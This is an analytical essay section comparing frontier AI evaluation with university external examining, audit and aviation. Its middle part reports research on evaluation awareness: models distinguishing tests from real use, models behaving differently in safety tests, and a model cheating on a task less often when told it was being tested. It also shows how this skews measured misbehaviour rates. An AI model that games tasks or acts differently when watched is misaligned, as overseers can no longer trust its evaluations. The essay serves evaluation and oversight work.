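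### A few developers, a new model every few months

The UK has well over a hundred universities, but only a handful of companies develop frontier models. An examiner who knows four universities from the inside can compare six of the 12,561 possible pairs among 159 universities. Five developers form only ten pairs, and one evaluator could compare them all. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes research on more than 30 frontier systems in two years, far more than the number of departments most external examiners ever see.

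The university lesson about comparability applies less strongly to AI. If the same team tests every model, evaluators don't need to share a standard, although that team's blind spots will then affect every result.

The lesson about reciprocity is stronger for AI, because five developers that test one another's models can hardly avoid depending on one another. Outliers are also harder to find. The Office for Students had 142 universities to compare, so it could pick out those whose results had risen unusually fast. With five developers, a statistician would struggle to tell leniency from normal variation.

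The pace of releases is another difference. Anthropic published the system card for Fable 5.1 on 1 September 2026 and released the next version 69 days later, on 9 November, according to its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). At that pace, an external examiner's four-year term would cover about 21 models, and an annual audit would take place once every five releases.

Universities' standards can slip a little with each year's students. If a developer's standards slipped by the same amount with each release, they would fall as far in one year as a university's would in five. The warning about drift is therefore stronger for AI. The four-year limit on examiners' terms is irrelevant to AI, because it reflects how long an academic needs to learn how a university works.

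Fast releases could also help evaluators to learn. An external examiner hardly ever finds out that she was wrong. An evaluator who predicts that a model will rarely mislead its users could check the prediction a few weeks after release, if the developer shared figures on how often it did. Evaluators would then become more accurate with experience, which doesn't seem to happen reliably with examiners.

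### The cost of a mistake

An undeserved upper second does limited harm, because at worst an employer may interview the wrong person and another graduate may miss out on the job. A model that helps somebody make a weapon could harm thousands of people, and a developer that has published the model's weights can't take them back.

High stakes don't resolve disagreements between experts, such as two biologists who interpret a test result differently. They also don't guarantee careful checking. Industrial pollution harms people's health, yet Gujarat's auditors reported false numbers.

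But the stakes do affect how much error is tolerable. Suppose outside checks miss a serious mistake in one case out of 50. In a department with 100 graduates a year, two people get the wrong degree class. If five developers each release five models a year, the same rate means one dangerous release every two years. Strong checks are therefore easier to justify in AI, and low cost, the best practical defence of external examining, matters less. External examining costs about £13 million a year for the whole country, which is good value when a mistake usually means a wrong degree class, but that figure is little help in deciding what would be reasonable to spend on checking a dangerous model.

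### A young science with repeatable tests

Academics have marked history essays for well over a century and can still disagree by a whole degree class. AI evaluators have had only a few years to develop their methods, so it would be surprising if they already agreed more on matters of judgement. The lesson from universities therefore applies more strongly to AI evaluation, though perhaps only temporarily. Historians disagree partly because there is no unit for measuring an essay's quality, whereas some of the disagreement between AI evaluators comes from poor tools and unfamiliar methods, and should shrink as the tools improve and evaluators gain experience.

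AI tests are also much easier to repeat than university assessments. A model can start the same task afresh 25 times, whereas a student rewriting an essay would remember the earlier attempts. Evaluators can therefore measure random error directly and average most of it away, which makes the marker studies less relevant to scores from automated tests.

Repeating a test exactly is still difficult for an outside evaluator. The Frontier Model Forum points out that this requires a nearly identical version of the model, the exact prompts and the scoring rules, some of which may reveal company secrets. Even then, the model's answers will vary. Repeating a test also doesn't show whether it measures the right thing or where the threshold should be. The university evidence on judgement applies fully to both questions.

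### When a model recognises a test

A student knows when she is sitting an exam, and her degree class describes only the work she did under assessment. An AI evaluator, however, usually wants to know how a model will behave with ordinary users. A test can show this only if the model behaves much the same way during testing as in ordinary use, and models can often distinguish the two.

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured how well 12 models can tell tests from real use. The researchers, two of whom work at the UK AI Security Institute, showed the models 413 transcripts from tests and 333 from real use and asked which were which. Their main score is roughly the chance that a model rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random transcript from real use, so guessing would give 50%. The models scored between 76% and 89%, and the newest model from each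 of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did better than that company's older ones.

Even if a model can recognise a test when asked, it may not consider the possibility unprompted, or it may behave the same whether or not it is being tested. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites research that treats recognising a test and acting on that recognition as separate abilities.

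*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026), published by OpenAI, compared how six models behaved in safety tests and in similar situations in real use. The models were working as agents on long tasks and met warnings, restrictions or obstacles. Surprisingly, all six handled these worse in the tests. Telling a model only that it was in a test made no significant difference. Telling it the purpose of the test made a large difference, and correct and incorrect descriptions moved the results in opposite directions. Similarly, a student who thinks the examiner wants a list of facts will write a different essay from one who knows the examiner wants an argument.

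A newer model may respond differently. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a small experiment, which it calls very tentative, in which Claude Fable 5.2 cheated on a task in 34% of attempts, but in only 7% when the prompt mentioned a test of its behaviour. Its predecessor cheated in 57% and 53% of attempts respectively. The experiment used only one task, so the result may not apply to others.

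Developers' own figures don't settle the matter. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Anthropic's reviewers linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice by the model in 43% of transcripts from automated audits of Claude Mythos 5.2, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. But cheema objects that Anthropic says little or nothing about whether those choices made the model look safer or less safe. Companies are also difficult to compare because they use different metrics, as *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) points out.

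### What this does to sampling

An external examiner can learn about 200 scripts from a sample of 20 if the department marked them all in the same way. If the markers knew in advance which 20 she would read, they could take special care over those, and she would learn much less about the rest. An AI evaluator has this problem whenever a model behaves differently in tests than in real use.

Suppose a model misbehaves in 2% of real tasks, but in only 0.5% of tasks that it recognises as tests. If it recognises 80% of the evaluator's tasks and treats the others as real, she will observe:

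0.8 × 0.5% + 0.2 × 2% = 0.8%

The evaluator will get about 0.8% whether she runs ten thousand tasks or a million. If the next model recognises 95% of the tasks as tests, the figure will fall to about 0.6%, and the model will seem safer although its users see no improvement. If a model instead misbehaves more often in the tasks it recognises, as OpenAI found, and does so in 5% of them, the first calculation gives 4.4%, and the test makes the model look worse than it is. An evaluator can't correct the figure without knowing whether recognising a test makes the model misbehave more or less often.

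This makes the universities' usual remedy, reading a larger or better-chosen sample, less effective for AI. A better remedy is to make the sample more like real use. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues tried this at OpenAI in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They took conversations between users and an earlier model, removed identifying details, kept the beginning of each conversation and had the new model write the next reply. They counted the bad replies to forecast how often they would occur in real use, and checked the forecast after the release. The models suspected they were being tested about as often in these simulations as in real use, and much less often than in traditional tests.

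The method was good at predicting which problems would become more or less common. It got the direction right in 12 of the 13 cases where the frequency of a type of prohibited content changed by a factor of at least 1.5, compared with seven of 13 for a set of prompts chosen because they had caused trouble before. It predicted exact rates less well. For GPT-5.4, its forecasts were no more accurate overall than assuming that rates had not changed since the previous model, and one kind of cheating was 21 times as common as predicted.

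A sample of ordinary use will also miss rare dangers. If one conversation in a million involves a serious attempt to build a weapon, a sample of 100,000 has only about a 10% chance of including one. Evaluators therefore still need artificial tests of the worst cases, even though a model may recognise that it is being tested. External examiners accept a similar compromise. Exeter's samples, for example, deliberately include borderline and extreme marks, which makes them useful for finding mistakes but poor for estimating how common mistakes are.

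Outside evaluators don't have access to a developer's private conversations. Williams and colleagues got weaker but still informative forecasts from a public collection of chats, so outside evaluators could use the same method if the developer let them run the unreleased model.

Sometimes an evaluator should say that she can't reach a conclusion. According to the forum post *where we are on evaluation awareness*, the outside evaluator Apollo Research saw early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 recognize tests so often that Apollo did not expect to learn much about the model's alignment (whether it would act as its developers intend) without substantial further experiments. An external examiner can similarly report that she did not receive enough evidence to do her job.

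### Financial audit and aviation

Proposals for outside checks on AI more often draw on financial audit and aviation certification than on universities. Brundage and colleagues, for example, want a body modelled on the American audit regulator to supervise AI auditors. Financial audit and aviation are better models for legal powers and penalties, but financial auditors and aviation certifiers have more to check against.

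| System | What the checker compares against | How a wrong judgement comes to light |
|---|---|---|
| Financial audit | Accounting standards and outside records | Unpaid debts, bankruptcies, inspections of audit files |
| Aviation certification | Detailed design rules, many with numbers | Accidents and faults in service |
| External examining | Written descriptions and a personal sense of the standard | Rarely at all |
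| Frontier AI evaluation | Test scores and, mostly, the developer's own thresholds | For some risks, incidents and monitoring after release |

A financial auditor can ask a bank to confirm how much cash a company has. She needs judgement to estimate how many of a lender's loans will go bad, but a few years later everyone can see how many did. A large airliner must be designed so that everyone on board can get out within 90 seconds using half the exits. When an aircraft crashes, investigators look for the cause and regulators can change the rules.

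In both auditing and aviation, evaluators still have ties to the companies they assess. Companies pay their own auditors, and the US aviation regulator delegates much of its certification work to manufacturers' employees. Congress tightened supervision of that arrangement after two Boeing 737 MAX crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people.

External examining is more useful for showing what happens when checkers have neither an agreed measure nor later events to correct them. Experienced examiners can disagree widely and still be confident that they share a standard. That standard can also change without any of them noticing, whereas an auditor who consistently overvalued loans would probably find out eventually.

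Frontier AI evaluation has something in common with all three. The score on a hacking test is a number, like the 90 seconds, while deciding whether a model could replace a rare expert is more like deciding whether an essay deserves a first. Incidents will reveal some wrong decisions, as they do in aviation. But a year without a disaster doesn't show that the evaluators were right about a model, because perhaps nobody seriously tried to misuse it.
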